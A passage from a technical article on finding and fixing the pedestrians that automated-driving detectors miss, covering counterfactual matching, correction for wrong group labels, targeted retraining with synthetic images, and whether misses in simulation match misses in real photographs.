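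Neither comparison changes the training data, so neither can prove that a gap is responsible for the misses. To prove that, testers have to fill the gap, retrain the detector and check whether it misses fewer pedestrians. They should also train a second detector with the same number of unrelated new images, because any additional data might help a little. Gannamaneni, Houben and Akila left retraining for future work.

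### Matching similar pedestrians

Rendering new pairs takes time and is impossible with real photographs, so testers can instead look for similar people in the data they have. Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila (2023) did this for the CARLA data from 2021 in *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals*. The counterfactual question is how well the network would have done if a different person had stood in much the same place.

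The researchers first found the two assets with the lowest average IoU, numbers 9 and 23, and the four with the highest. For each pedestrian in the smaller group of a comparison, the program searched the other group for the most similar one, based on distance from the car, visible share of the body, number of pixels, box size and horizontal position. These values all ran from 0 to 1, and the program discarded any pair that differed by more than 0.2 overall. The researchers then averaged the difference in IoU over the remaining pairs.

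| Compared with | Asset 9: raw gap | Asset 9: after matching | Asset 23: raw gap | Asset 23: after matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asset 4 | 0.163 | 0.009 | 0.183 | 0.222 |
| Asset 8 | 0.156 | 0.051 | 0.176 | 0.238 |
| Asset 24 | 0.174 | 0.023 | 0.193 | 0.221 |
| Asset 26 | 0.183 | −0.027 | 0.203 | 0.240 |

Before matching, assets 9 and 23 perform similarly badly. After matching, asset 9 does nearly as well as the others, while asset 23 does even worse than before. Asset 9 apparently did badly only because its pedestrians stood in difficult places. The good assets also did badly there. For example, pedestrians of asset 26 that closely matched one from asset 9 had an average IoU of 0.38, compared with 0.62 for the rest of asset 26.

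The counts in the training data fit this explanation. Asset 9 appeared about as often as assets 4 and 24, so more pictures of it probably wouldn't help, and a team would do better to look for what its difficult positions have in common. Asset 23 appeared only half as often as asset 26, so more pictures of it might help. But asset 8 did well with little data, and the matching did not include clothing, so asset 23's colours may also be hard to distinguish from the street.

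The experiment has two limitations for studying missed pedestrians. The researchers excluded everyone with an IoU of zero, so the analysis covers people the network outlined badly but not those it missed completely. They also measured performance on the training images, where the network may outline a rare asset better than it would in new scenes. Testers could apply the same matching to new images, include complete misses, and record whether each pedestrian was found or missed instead of the IoU.

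Matching accounts only for recorded properties. If asset 23 had often stood in shadow and nobody had recorded shadows, the program would attribute the misses to the asset.

### Children and skin colour in real images

Researchers can use automatic labels to look for groups that a detector misses more often in real photographs, but they have to allow for wrong labels, which make two groups look more alike than they are. Suppose a detector misses 12% of the people labelled young and 5% of those labelled adult. If only 56% of the people labelled young are young, as in Cityscapes, the other 44% are adults, who lower the group's miss rate.

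Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues derive a correction for this. If the labelling errors are unrelated to the detector's errors, it follows from their formula that

true difference = observed difference / (precision of label A + precision of label B − 1)

With precisions of 56% and 99%, the divisor is 0.55, and the observed difference of 7 percentage points becomes about 13. The corrected miss rates are 17.6% for young people and 4.9% for adults. If the two precisions add up to 100%, the labels contain no information and the formula has no solution, so the researchers discard such groups.

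The researchers tested the method on portraits with known labels, using a classifier that should have recognised a person in each picture. Among women with hats, the error rate measured with CLIP's labels was 38%. The correction raised it to 61%, close to the true 69%. For people with hats and no beard, the corrected rate was 69%, well above the true 51%. The researchers consider an overestimate safer than an underestimate, but it can also lead a team to work on a gap that barely matters.

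They then examined three pedestrian models on street and railway photographs. The program searched for properties, alone or in pairs, with high error rates. The table shows the worst of the five highest-ranked groups for each model, after correction. The average is calculated from the published differences.

| Model and dataset | Average error rate | Worst group: share of pedestrians | Worst group: corrected error rate |
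|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 5.7% | 14% | 22% |
| SETR, Cityscapes | 1.5% | 9% | 10% |
| Panoptic-FCN, RailSem19 | about 54% to 64% | 8% | 100% |

The average for RailSem19 is uncertain because the published differences for two groups imply different averages. An average of 64% would put the worst group at about 110%, so the program may have capped an impossible estimate at 100%. Either way, a corrected rate of exactly 100% is not strong evidence that the model misses everyone in the group.

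The weak groups for the first two models are often defined by skin colour, clothing colour or occlusion. The researchers note that BDD100K contains many night scenes and Cityscapes many greyish ones, so low contrast may be part of the reason. The skin colour result is more reliable in BDD100K than in Cityscapes, where 45% of the people labelled dark-skinned were not. Given the precisions above, the correction multiplies any difference between dark and white skin, including one due to chance, by about 1.2 in BDD100K and by 2 in Cityscapes.

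The 2021 CARLA test does not settle whether gaps in the training data explain the misses. Most of the white-skinned assets scored lower than the brown and tanned ones, but each asset also had its own clothes, hair and build. With 26 figures standing at one spot in daylight, those differences could easily explain the scores instead of skin colour.

The railway model's main weakness was in detecting young people. The researchers had removed the smallest figures, so tiny and distant children cannot explain all of it, but the remaining young people may have been smaller than the adults. The "young" label was also right for only 42% of the 60 cut-outs checked. Its true precision could be anywhere from about 30% to 54%, so correcting for the wrong labels could multiply the observed difference by anything from two to nearly four.

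In the fairness tests described at the start, detectors missed children more often than adults in nearly every case. Testers could follow up by comparing each child with adults of the same pixel height, visibility and brightness. If the difference remained, a shortage of children in the training data would be a more likely cause, and the team would have a good reason to collect or render more images of children.

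## Closing the gaps with targeted data and retraining

A detector that misses children because it was trained on too few of them needs more images of children in its training data. A team can render new images, record new footage, search its existing recordings or insert children into real photographs. It can also give more weight to the few examples it already has. After retraining, the team has to test whether the detector now finds children in general or only those in the new images.

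### Where new examples come from

| Method | Fits best when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Render the missing scenes | the combination is rare or dangerous and the simulator has enough suitable 3D people | the detector may learn peculiarities of the simulator |
| Record them on the road | the condition is common but the recording cars avoided it, such as rainy evenings | slow for rare combinations, and people have to label the images |
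| Search unlabelled recordings | the team has far more video than it can label | the search may overlook the same people as the detector |
| Insert people into real photographs | the people are rare but the streets and the light are ordinary | wrong shadows or edges can give the inserted people away |
| Weight hard examples more | the training data already contain some examples | adds no new people or scenes |

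Recording enough examples of the rarest cases is impractical. If one pedestrian in 10,000 is a half-hidden child in reflective clothing at night, a team would have to record about five million pedestrians to get 500 such children. The team can stage some conditions instead, for example by having adults in dark coats stand behind parked cars at dusk on a closed road.

Searching old recordings for low-confidence detections can miss people the detector overlooks completely, because they may not produce even a low-confidence box. Better clues are a track that breaks off for a few frames and then resumes, or a person found by a second detector but not by the first. Text labels from a model such as CLIP also help, but they produce some false matches and miss some people. At the error rates of CLIP's "construction worker" label on railway images, a team that wants 500 workers has to check about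 770 candidates, and its recordings have to contain about 910 workers.

*Scalable Active Learning for Object Detection* (Haussmann, Fenzi and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2020) compared automatic and manual selection of night images for improving detection of pedestrians and cyclists. The automatic method favoured images on which several versions of a detector gave conflicting results. Adding the automatically selected images to the training data improved average precision about three times as much as adding the manually selected ones for pedestrians, and more than four times as much for bicycles.

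### One failure condition from specification to test

Suppose paired renderings show that at dusk, when about 40% of the body is hidden, a detector misses 25% of people in dark coats but only 6% of the same people in pale coats.

The team first specifies the new images, which should show people 30% to 60% hidden, at distances of 5 to 40 metres, wearing many different dark coats, on many different streets. The set should also include similar scenes in which the detector does well, such as the same people in pale coats, and scenes with dark bins or bollards but no people. Without these scenes, the detector may learn to report a person wherever something dark sticks out from behind a car. The team also decides in advance what counts as a repair, for example a miss rate below 10% among people who were not in the detector's training data.

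VALERIE's developers used a program to find which kinds of real pedestrian their synthetic data still lacked. Hagn describes each pedestrian by ten numbers: the position and size of the bounding box (four numbers), the distance, the number of visible pixels, the occlusion and three measures of contrast. Principal component analysis, a standard technique, condenses these into two, which place each pedestrian as a point on a plane. The program draws an outline around the synthetic points and lists the real CityPersons pedestrians outside it. With one of the outlines Hagn considers reasonable, 70 real pedestrians lay outside after one VALERIE sequence, 38 after a second was added and 35 after two more. The count depends heavily on how tightly the outline follows the points, and ranged from 6 to 576 for the first sequence alone. The program can also miss pedestrians who are unusual in ways the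 two numbers don't capture, such as their clothing, which is not among the original ten.

For the coats, the team chooses rendering and orders 600 images. The renderer supplies the labels, but they have to follow the same convention as the old ones. Grau and Hagn store two boxes for each person, one around the whole body and one around the visible part. If a car hides the lower 40% of someone's body, the second box covers 60% of the first, so the IoU between them is 0.6. If the car hides 55%, the IoU is 0.45. Mixing the two conventions would teach the detector contradictory box sizes, and some people it had found would count as missed because the IoU was too low.

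The old training set has 10,000 images, of which 50 show the condition. Adding 600 new images that all show it raises the share from 0.5% to about 6%, or slightly less if some of them are harmless comparison scenes. Training on the new images alone would be quicker, but a network trained only on new examples tends to get worse at what it learned before. The rendered images should also include ordinary scenes, because if every one contained a half-hidden person, the detector could learn to associate a rendered look with one.

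The team then retrains the detector several times from different random starting points, because results vary from run to run. It also trains a control detector with 600 unrelated rendered images. Suppose that, of 200 people in fresh scenes, the old detector misses 50, the control detector 44 and the retrained detector 16. The miss rate has fallen by 17 percentage points, of which three came from having more images of any kind and 14 from the targeted images.

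### Weighting people who resemble the missed ones

Training adjusts a network to reduce its loss, a number that adds up its errors over all examples. If some examples count more in the loss, training does more to reduce the errors on them. In 2022, Hagn and Grau used this weighting to apply what they had learned from pedestrians missed in synthetic scenes to real training images.

They ran a detector on VALERIE images and kept only the pedestrians it missed, each described by the ten factors above. From these they calculated the average missed pedestrian *m* and the covariance matrix *V*, which records how much the factors vary and how they vary together. For every real pedestrian *o* in CityPersons, they then calculated the distance to that average and turned it into a weight:

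d = √((o − m)ᵀ V⁻¹ (o − m))

weight = 1 / (1 + d)

This is the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a difference as small if missed pedestrians commonly differ by that much. A real pedestrian identical to the average missed one gets a weight of 1, and one at a distance of 3 gets 0.25. The background usually gets a fixed weight of 0.5.

According to Hagn, detectors retrained in this way improved on the best log-average miss rates on CityPersons at the time. Most of the gain came from far fewer false alarms, and the detectors found only slightly more pedestrians. The weights may explain this. With ten factors, the mean squared distance of the missed pedestrians from their average is 10, so a typical one is about 3.2 away and a real person like them gets a weight of about 0.24. An error on the background is therefore weighted about twice as heavily in the loss as an error on a typical hard pedestrian.

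The distance also grows on either side of the average. If the missed pedestrians are 60% hidden on average, someone who is 90% hidden gets the same weight as someone who is 30% hidden, other things being equal. A team that mainly wants fewer misses could instead directly raise the weight of pedestrians who meet its failure condition, as Lyssenko and colleagues did for pedestrians in danger.

### Measured gains from targeted images

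The early retraining experiments were on car detection. In *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (2018), Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues composed road images from parameters, kept those on which a detector failed and added them to its training data. This improved the detector more than conventional augmentation, which only alters existing images, for example by cropping or blurring them.

In *Scenic*, which presents a language for describing random scenes, Fremont, Dreossi and colleagues (2019) then tested a single failure condition. They trained a detector on 5,000 images from *Grand Theft Auto V* and replaced 5% of them with scenes in which one car partly hides another. On new scenes of this kind, precision rose from about 63% to 69%, but recall only from about 66% to 67%. The detector made fewer false or badly placed detections, but missed almost as many cars as before. Results on ordinary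 images stayed the same.

#### People inserted into Cityscapes

In *Adversarial Appearance Learning in Augmented Cityscapes for Pedestrian Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, Savkin, Lapotre and colleagues (2025) inserted one to five virtual people into each of the 2,975 Cityscapes training images. Their program uses the dataset's stereo images to find free ground, so that the figures don't overlap walls or cars, and renders each person with the real camera's settings. A generative network then adapts the lighting. It trains against a second network, the discriminator, which learns to distinguish the generated images from real ones.

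The usual version of this method removed the inserted people. The altered pictures contained more pedestrians than the real ones, so the generator could make its output harder to distinguish from real pictures by erasing them. The researchers therefore used two discriminators, one given only the pedestrians and the other given only the rest of the picture.

They trained two models on the original and on the altered images and tested both on real Cityscapes images. Mask R-CNN, which outlines each person separately, improved its average precision for people from 33.0 to 35.6. When any outline with an IoU above 0.5 counted as correct, its average precision rose from 67.7 to 74.2. DeepLabv3, which labels pixels, barely improved its IoU for people, from 77.1% to 77.3%. One possible reason is that people who appear small in an image count for little in a score based on pixels.

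Both models date from 2017, although the paper appeared in 2025. The researchers also inserted people at random free spots and tested on ordinary street scenes, so the result shows that adding pedestrians helps in general, but not that it fixes a particular failure.

#### Mixed synthetic and real training

In *Generative Texture Diversification of 3D Pedestrians for Robust Autonomous Driving Perception*, Bhowmick, Özeren and colleagues (2026) trained the 2023 detector YOLOv7 on different mixtures of real and rendered images. The table gives average precision for pedestrians in real test images from KITTI and BDD100K, two collections of street recordings. In each column, the real training images come from the same collection as the test images.

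| Training images | KITTI | BDD100K |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 real | 88.0% | 67.3% |
| 6,000 real and 6,000 synthetic | 91.7% | 70.0% |
| 8,000 real | – | 68.7% |
| 4,000 real and 4,000 synthetic | – | 54.9% |
| 3,000 real and 3,000 synthetic | 45.1% | – |

Adding synthetic images to the training data improved detection, but replacing real images with synthetic ones made it much worse. For BDD100K, adding 2,000 real images raised the score by 1.4 percentage points, while adding 6,000 synthetic images raised it by 2.7, so each real image helped more on average. A team that can render thousands of images overnight may still prefer synthetic ones.

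The fall from 88.0% to 45.1% on KITTI is surprisingly large. The researchers did not train a detector on the 3,000 real images alone, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from having fewer real images and how much from the synthetic ones. Detectors trained on the larger mixtures also took more training steps, because every detector went through its whole training set 50 times.

The same approach failed for detectors that work on laser-scanner points. Adding 4,000 synthetic scans lowered the score on A2D2 from 34.4% to 27.5%. The researchers attribute this to differences in sensor geometry and point density. A team that retrains a camera detector and a laser detector with the same synthetic scenes therefore has to check both.

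#### Rare attributes from an image generator

Alonso, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *A Data-Centric Approach to Pedestrian Attribute Recognition*, came closest to repairing chosen weaknesses. Their network describes people in cropped surveillance images, for example as bald or under 16, rather than detecting them. The researchers identified attributes with few examples or poor scores, wrote descriptions of people with those attributes, and used Stable Diffusion 3 to generate matching images. They then added noise and blur to make the images resemble security camera footage.

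The table shows F1 scores, in per cent, for different numbers of generated images per real one. The first three score columns are for the RAPv1 dataset, and the last is for RAPzs, where nobody in the test images appears in the training images.

| Generated per real image | Bald | Short skirt | Under 16 | Under 16, new people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 47.5 | 68.6 | 75.8 | 59.0 |
| 1 | 60.6 | 68.5 | 76.8 | 48.0 |
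| 3 | 59.7 | 65.5 | 78.1 | 58.7 |
| 5 | 63.5 | 63.5 | 76.2 | 56.4 |

The score for baldness rose greatly with the first batch and little after that. The score for short skirts never improved, and the score for under-16s rose on RAPv1 but never on new people. If these results carry over to detection, generated images of children may not help a detector find children who were not in its training data.

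Alonso and colleagues used a pedestrian detector to crop the generated people. If a team used the detector it wanted to repair to draw boxes in generated images, it would get boxes only for people the detector already finds, and none for the missed people it needs most.

#### A proposal for the whole loop

Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues (2025), in *A Concept for Requirements-Driven Identification and Mitigation of Dataset Gaps*, propose to connect such steps to safety requirements. For every condition *o* in the ODD, the detector's performance *s* has to reach a target τ with a chosen confidence:

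P(s ≥ τ | o) ≥ 1 − α

If a condition fails this test, either the detector is too weak or there are too few results to tell. Suppose the requirement is a miss rate of at most 5%, with 95% confidence. A detector that misses none of 20 people doesn't meet it, because its true miss rate could be as high as 14%. In that case, the team should test more scenes. A detector that misses 40 of 200 people has a confirmed weakness, and the team should consider new training data only after confirming a weakness in this way.

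The proposal also separates uncertainty that more data can reduce from uncertainty that comes from the image itself, such as noise. It would address only the first kind, by adding synthetic scenes to real training data in repeated rounds. Moustafa and colleagues, three of whom work at Bosch, present no experiment, so their abstract's claim that the process improves performance remains untested.

### Few 3D people teach only those people

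A team can render 100,000 pictures from ten 3D models of people, but the pictures will still show only ten faces, ten builds and ten sets of clothes, and the detector may learn to recognise those ten people rather than pedestrians in general.

Grau and Hagn trained a segmentation network on each successive version of VALERIE and SynPeDS and measured how well it labelled people in real Cityscapes images. Networks trained on versions with more distinct people generally did better, and the one trained on all of VALERIE came within 1% of one trained on Cityscapes. Adding more frames did not make up for having fewer distinct people. Networks trained on VALERIE scored higher over all classes than those trained on SynPeDS, with far fewer images, and the SynPeDS results got worse when its fourth tranche was added.

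The versions differed in where they placed people as well as in how many they included, and the fourth tranche placed its pedestrians in unnatural positions. Hagn therefore compared where people appear in the synthetic images and in Cityscapes. The two VALERIE versions with the most realistic positions also had the highest scores for people. But the fifth tranche of SynPeDS did better than the fourth although its positions were less realistic, which he attributes to its additional people. The comparison suggests that both the number of people and their positions matter, but it does not show how many people are enough.

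*UnrealEvent* (Schoovaerts, Ning and Vandewalle, 2026) rendered 50,692 frames for event cameras, whose pixels respond only to changes in brightness. The scenes contain six vehicle models but just one pedestrian model. A YOLOv8 detector trained on these frames reached an average precision of 0.89 for pedestrians and 0.99 for vehicles on other synthetic images, but only 0.06 and 0.07 on real recordings. After further training on 2,436 real images, those scores rose to 0.36 and 0.61.

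Schoovaerts and colleagues attribute the remaining gap between pedestrians and vehicles largely to their use of a single pedestrian model. This is plausible, but their experiment did not vary the number of models, and pedestrians are also harder to detect with event cameras because they are small and move slowly. An earlier detector trained only on real recordings from the same collection scored 0.13 for pedestrians and 0.31 for vehicles, a wider relative gap.

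In their control experiment, a detector trained from scratch on only the same 2,436 real images averaged 0.501 over both classes. Pre-training on synthetic images gave 0.496 when the researchers then retrained the whole network, and 0.481 when they retrained only its last part. The synthetic images therefore gave no measurable benefit, and the rise from 0.06 to 0.36 is not evidence that they helped.

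Added variety must be visible in the images the detector receives. Bhowmick and colleagues turned one 3D person into many by generating new faces, which saves the work of modelling new bodies. But the head of a pedestrian 100 pixels tall is only about 12 pixels high, and the coat, build and posture are the same in every version. They didn't train a detector with a single face for comparison, so the gains they reported may have come from the streets and lighting in the synthetic scenes. Only 35 of the roughly 24,000 faces used to train the face generator belonged to people over 70, so the new faces would underrepresent older people.

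For the dark coats, the team would do better to spend its budget on 60 people in ten pictures each than on six people in 100 pictures each.

### Telling repair from memorising

A detector that has memorised the new pictures does well on them and on anything very similar. Testers can expose this by moving away from the training images in steps. These invented miss rates for the dark-coat condition show what they might find:

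| Test scenes | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| the 600 new training images | 25% | 1% |
| new streets, same 3D people | 25% | 5% |
| new streets, new 3D people and coats | 25% | 18% |
| real photographs | 22% | 20% |

After retraining, misses fell by four fifths in new streets but by little more than a quarter with new people, so the detector has mostly learned the 3D models it was trained on. A team that tested only in new streets would report only the larger improvement. The small improvement on real photographs confirms that the retrained detector is hardly safer.

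The team can't use the scenes that revealed a failure to confirm that retraining fixed it. It needs a second set of scenes with different people, coats and streets, and it shouldn't check the results on that set too often. Suppose it trains ten versions of the detector, all with a true miss rate of 10%, and tests each on 200 different people. The version that scores best will typically have a measured miss rate of about 7%, by chance. If the team ships that version because of its score, it will overestimate the detector's performance. It can avoid this by testing the chosen version on a final set that it uses only once.

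*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026), a benchmark for complete driving models in the CARLA simulator, shows how much performance can depend on familiar scenes. It has 100 pairs of short routes. Both routes in a pair have the same location, traffic and goal, but one contains a standard CARLA scenario and the other an unfamiliar variant, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian.

Seven recent driving models completed an average of 63% of the familiar routes and 48% of the unfamiliar ones. The published average drop of 22.8% is relative to each model's completion rate on the familiar routes. A rule-based program with access to the true positions of all objects completed 97.0% of the familiar routes and 95.3% of the unfamiliar ones, so nearly all the unfamiliar routes were solvable.

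In one scenario, a small group of pedestrians walks along the lane ahead of the car. SimLingo, a driving model that combines vision and language, collided in 87% of these runs. Its score, which combines success with driving quality, fell from 98.5 to 19.7 out of 100. Its written output often described a car or a cyclist that wasn't there. In a roadworks scenario, a model given the true positions of objects went from a perfect score to zero when the researchers removed the traffic cones and left the large warning sign, apparently because it had learned to avoid cones rather than obstacles in general.

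These are failures of whole driving models, some of them with perfect information about their surroundings, so they don't measure how many pedestrians a detector misses. But a retrained detector can take the same kind of shortcut, for example by learning the outline of the parked van that hides people in all the new images. A paired test with a different van would reveal this. Gerstenecker and colleagues also forbid training on the benchmark's routes, scenarios and 3D models, because the benchmark would then no longer test how a model handles unfamiliar scenes. Geiger, quoted in Futurism, suspects that much of the strong performance on driving benchmarks is memorisation.

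The team also has to check conditions it didn't try to improve, since retraining changes the whole network and can make detection worse in them. These losses are harder to detect than the intended improvement. A fall in the miss rate from 25% to 8% is clear with 100 people. To have an 80% chance of noticing a rise from 2% to 3%, the team needs about 3,800 people for each detector if it tests the old and new detectors on different people. Testing both on the same people usually takes fewer. The team should also count false alarms in scenes without pedestrians, since a detector can miss fewer people by reporting pedestrians more often, whether or not they are there.

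For the last check, the team needs real images it has never used for training. A hundred photographs of volunteers in dark coats behind parked cars at dusk would be enough to confirm a repair as large as the one above.

### When another sensor or a slower car works better

Retraining can't help if the image doesn't capture the pedestrian. In the low-light experiment by Pais and colleagues, the detector failed completely in the weakest light unless the camera raised its gain. New training images might not have achieved the same improvement. A simple check is to show people the full-resolution images in which the detector missed a pedestrian. If they can't see the pedestrian either, the problem lies with the camera or the light.

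Where people can see the pedestrian in the images, the team can train with increasing numbers of new images and plot the miss rate. Suppose it falls from 25% to 14% with 300 images, to 12% with 600 and to 11.5% with 1,200. More images of this kind will then not bring it down to a target of 5%. More varied people or a larger network may still help, but the team should also consider changing the system around the detector.

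A thermal camera can detect a warm body in a dark coat, and radar and laser scanners don't depend on daylight. But an extra sensor helps only if the software acts on its data. At least one of the two cars that kept hitting the mannequin in the IIHS test had radar. In Fail2Drive, the only driving model with a laser scanner hit obstacles that were clearly visible in its laser data. So the team has to test the combined system in the same failure conditions.

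Driving more slowly can also make a weak detector sufficient. With the delay and wet-road braking assumed earlier, a car needs 31 metres to stop from 50 km/h but only 21 metres from 40 km/h. If the detector reliably finds people in dark coats at dusk only up to 25 metres, it fails at 50 km/h but passes at 40 km/h without retraining.

The team can write such a limit into the ODD, for example by allowing only 40 km/h on wet roads after sunset, or by excluding unlit roads altogether. The car then has to recognise when the limit applies, which it can do for darkness, rain and its own speed, but not for the clothing or occlusion of a pedestrian it hasn't detected. If a failure depends on clothing or occlusion, the team has to improve the detector, use another sensor, or make the car drive as if an undetected pedestrian might be there.

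## Whether failures in simulation predict failures on the road

A team may lower a car's speed limit because its detector finds people in dark coats only up to 25 metres, and the team may have measured that distance entirely on rendered images. On the road the distance could be 15 metres or 40. People may call a simulation realistic because its images look real to a person, because the detector's average score is the same on simulated and real images, or because the detector misses the same people in both. A team can treat a particular simulated miss as a warning about a real one only if the third is true, and the first two don't guarantee it.

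### Equal averages, different people

Suppose a team photographs 1,000 pedestrians, rebuilds every scene in a simulator and runs one detector on both versions. The detector misses 100 people in the photographs and 100 in the rendered images, a miss rate of 10% each time. The paired results could still look like this:

| | Missed in simulation | Found in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Missed in the photograph | 0 | 100 |
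| Found in the photograph | 100 | 800 |

No pedestrian missed in the simulation is also missed in the photographs. Engineers who studied the simulated misses would work on problems that don't occur in the photographs and learn nothing about the 100 people the detector misses there. Yet the detector gets the same result in both versions for 80% of the pedestrians, because most people are easy to find in either. If the two sets of misses were unrelated, about ten people would appear in both by chance, and the agreement would be 82%.

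Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It is −0.11 for the table above. If the two versions shared 60 of the 100 misses, the observed agreement would rise only from 80% to 92%, but kappa would rise to 0.56.

A team looking for failure conditions does not need the detector to miss the same people in simulation as in photographs. If it misses about 25% of half-hidden people in dark coats and 5% of everyone else in both, the simulation has identified the right condition. But the team has to compare the miss rates for each condition.

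### The same streets in photographs and in a game engine

In *The validation of simulation for testing deep learning-based object recognition*, Fokkinga, te Hofsté and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO compared real and simulated results for vehicle detection. They used five recorded drives from KITTI and their copies in Virtual KITTI 2, which imitates the recordings frame by frame in a game engine. The table shows results for the larger of two YOLOv8 detectors. The score is average precision with an IoU threshold of 0.25, and the miss rates were calculated from the published counts.

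| Drive | Score, real | Score, simulated | Vehicles missed, real | Vehicles missed, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded city street | 0.75 | 0.63 | 12% | 32% |
| City road and busy junction | 0.50 | 0.50 | 33% | 33% |
| Junction, camera mostly still | 0.63 | 0.66 | 21% | 20% |
| Forest road | 0.86 | 0.88 | 8% | 6% |
| Motorway | 0.65 | 0.60 | 21% | 33% |

On the city road with the junction, the averages are nearly identical, and a test that treats the two sets of frames as unrelated finds no difference (p = 0.48). A test that compares each real frame with its copy does find one (p = 0.014). It is more sensitive because the large differences between frames, such as between a full street and an empty one, cancel out. But it still compares scores for whole frames, so a photograph and its copy can have the same score even if the detector misses the left-hand car in one and the right-hand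 car in the other.

Some of the gap on the crowded street comes from the labels. The simulator labels cars that are almost completely hidden, but the people who labelled the photographs left out many of them. Fokkinga and colleagues removed every box less than 15 pixels wide or high, a limit they call arbitrary, but the difference remained. The copies also lack some of the real traffic. One forest frame shows three cars where the photograph shows at least five. Before a team compares misses, it has to check that both versions contain the same people and are labelled under the same rule about who is visible enough to count.

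#### Night and rain at one junction

The TNO researchers also rebuilt a junction in Eindhoven and varied the light and weather. They labelled 60 real frames for each condition and rendered 1,000, with vehicles placed at random in the lanes, so these images are not paired. The larger detector's average precision was:

| Condition | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight, dry | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Daylight, rain | 0.79 | 0.72 |
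| Night, dry | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Night, rain | 0.61 | 0.59 |

A team that had only the simulated scores would conclude that darkness is the problem and that rain makes no difference. In the real images, neither darkness nor rain does much harm alone, but adding rain at night lowers the score by 0.15. The interaction, in the sense used earlier for clothing and light, is −0.15 in the real images and +0.04 in the simulated ones. The real and simulated scores for a rainy night are nearly equal only because the simulation exaggerates the effect of darkness and leaves out the effect of rain at night.

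The real frames for each condition come from a single 15-minute video, so the drop on the rainy night may be partly due to that evening's traffic. The detector also had particular trouble with the simulated trucks. Still, the simulation pointed to the wrong condition even though its images looked realistic to the researchers. Fokkinga and colleagues cite a similar mismatch between two large datasets. Detectors did best in overcast weather in the real images of BDD100K, but in clear weather in the synthetic images of SHIFT.

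### Counting missed and false warnings

Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao (2024), in *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration*, turn the comparison of individual images into a measure. They define four kinds of fidelity for a synthetic image *x*ₛ, a real image *x*ᵣ that matches the same scene description, and a detector *f*:

- input fidelity: the pixels of *x*ₛ and *x*ᵣ differ by no more than a set limit
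- feature fidelity: the values inside the network differ by no more than a set limit
- output fidelity: the outputs *f*(*x*ₛ) and *f*(*x*ᵣ) differ by no more than a set limit
- safety-aware fidelity: *f*(*x*ₛ) and *f*(*x*ᵣ) contain the same errors about objects that matter for safety

Photorealism usually means input fidelity. Input fidelity guarantees output fidelity only if the detector is robust enough that no change to the pixels within the limit can alter its output by more than the permitted amount. Neural networks often fail this condition, since changes too small for a person to notice can make them miss an object.

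Safety-aware fidelity is usefully less strict than output fidelity. If the car is moving slowly and the detector misses a pedestrian 200 metres away only in the synthetic image, because the simulator drew them badly, the mismatch doesn't count. If the detector misses a person directly ahead in both the real and synthetic images, the synthetic image is faithful because it reproduces the dangerous error.

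Under the formal definition, a simulated result is faithful if at least one real image with the same description gives the same result. This condition is easy to meet when the description is vague. The detector will probably miss the child in at least one of the many photographs that fit "child, night, wet road", so nearly any simulated miss with that description would count as faithful. Cheng and colleagues avoid this problem in their experiment by comparing each synthetic image with one particular photograph.

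The comparison can go wrong in two ways. A missed warning is an object that the detector misses in the photograph but finds in the synthetic image, and a false warning is the reverse. In one example, six cars are near enough to matter. The detector misses two of them in the photograph but finds both in the synthetic image, which makes two missed warnings. It also finds the leftmost car in the photograph but misses it in the synthetic image, which makes one false warning. The image therefore has three inconsistent predictions.

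A false warning makes engineers look for a problem that doesn't exist, while a missed warning leaves a dangerous failure undiscovered. Cheng and colleagues add the two errors together, but a team that wants to use clean simulation results as evidence of safety should report missed warnings separately.

#### Calibrating the generator

The researchers took 90 KITTI photographs and made three synthetic versions of each. One had the visual style of images from the CARLA simulator. For the other two, an image generator redrew the photograph from its outlines or from its depth map. They ran three detectors on all of them. Then they adjusted the contrast, brightness and sharpness of the synthetic images, each from 0.8 to 1.2 times the original in steps of 0.1, and looked for the setting with the fewest inconsistent predictions. This makes 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 settings. The table gives the totals for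 the best and worst of them:

| Detector | CARLA style | Redrawn from outlines | Redrawn from depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 105 to 123 | 216 to 231 | 230 to 240 |
| Faster R-CNN | 215 to 244 | 475 to 512 | 592 to 610 |
| SSD300 | 105 to 130 | 107 to 117 | 240 to 256 |

The best setting had 3% to 19% fewer inconsistencies than the worst. The unadjusted images are among the 125 settings, so the improvement over them can be no larger. Switching generators usually made more difference than adjusting one. For FCOS, even the worst setting of the CARLA style had far fewer inconsistencies than the best setting of the other two. But the best result still had more than one inconsistency per photograph, which is far too many for a team to assume that the detector's misses in simulation would also occur on the road.

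The best setting also depended on the detector. For the CARLA style, FCOS's results best matched those on the photographs at high contrast and high brightness, and SSD300's did so at low contrast and slightly reduced brightness. A team that calibrates its simulator for one detector therefore has to check the calibration again after retraining or replacing that detector.

Cheng and colleagues chose the settings and scored them on the same 90 photographs, and they leave testing whether a calibration holds for new scenes to future work. They used only an object's size in the image to decide whether it mattered. They made their synthetic images from real photographs, so the objects kept their positions and much of their shape. Results on scenes that a simulator builds from scratch would probably agree less well with results on real photographs.

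### Building pairs from labels

Rebuilding photographed scenes by hand takes a lot of work. Rosenzweig and colleagues (2021), whose method Fokkinga and colleagues summarise, create pairs of real and synthetic images automatically. A generative network produces a new image from the pixel labels of a real street photograph. The new image has the same layout and ground truth as the photograph, so a tester can run a segmentation network on both and compare the errors.

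The method measures how closely the scores on real and generated images correlate, compares how the errors are distributed, and trains another network to tell real images from generated ones. The first two checks are more relevant to a safety test than the third, which shows only whether that network can distinguish the images.

Ordinary pixel labels mark which regions belong to a person but don't record clothing. The generator can therefore produce a pale coat where the photograph shows a dark one. If the detector misses only the person in the photograph, the cause may be the different coat rather than a flaw in the generated image. The method is better suited to questions about position, size and occlusion than to questions about clothing. It also needs labelled photographs, so it can't create the rare layouts that led testers to use simulation.

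### A simulated crossing repeated with a real car

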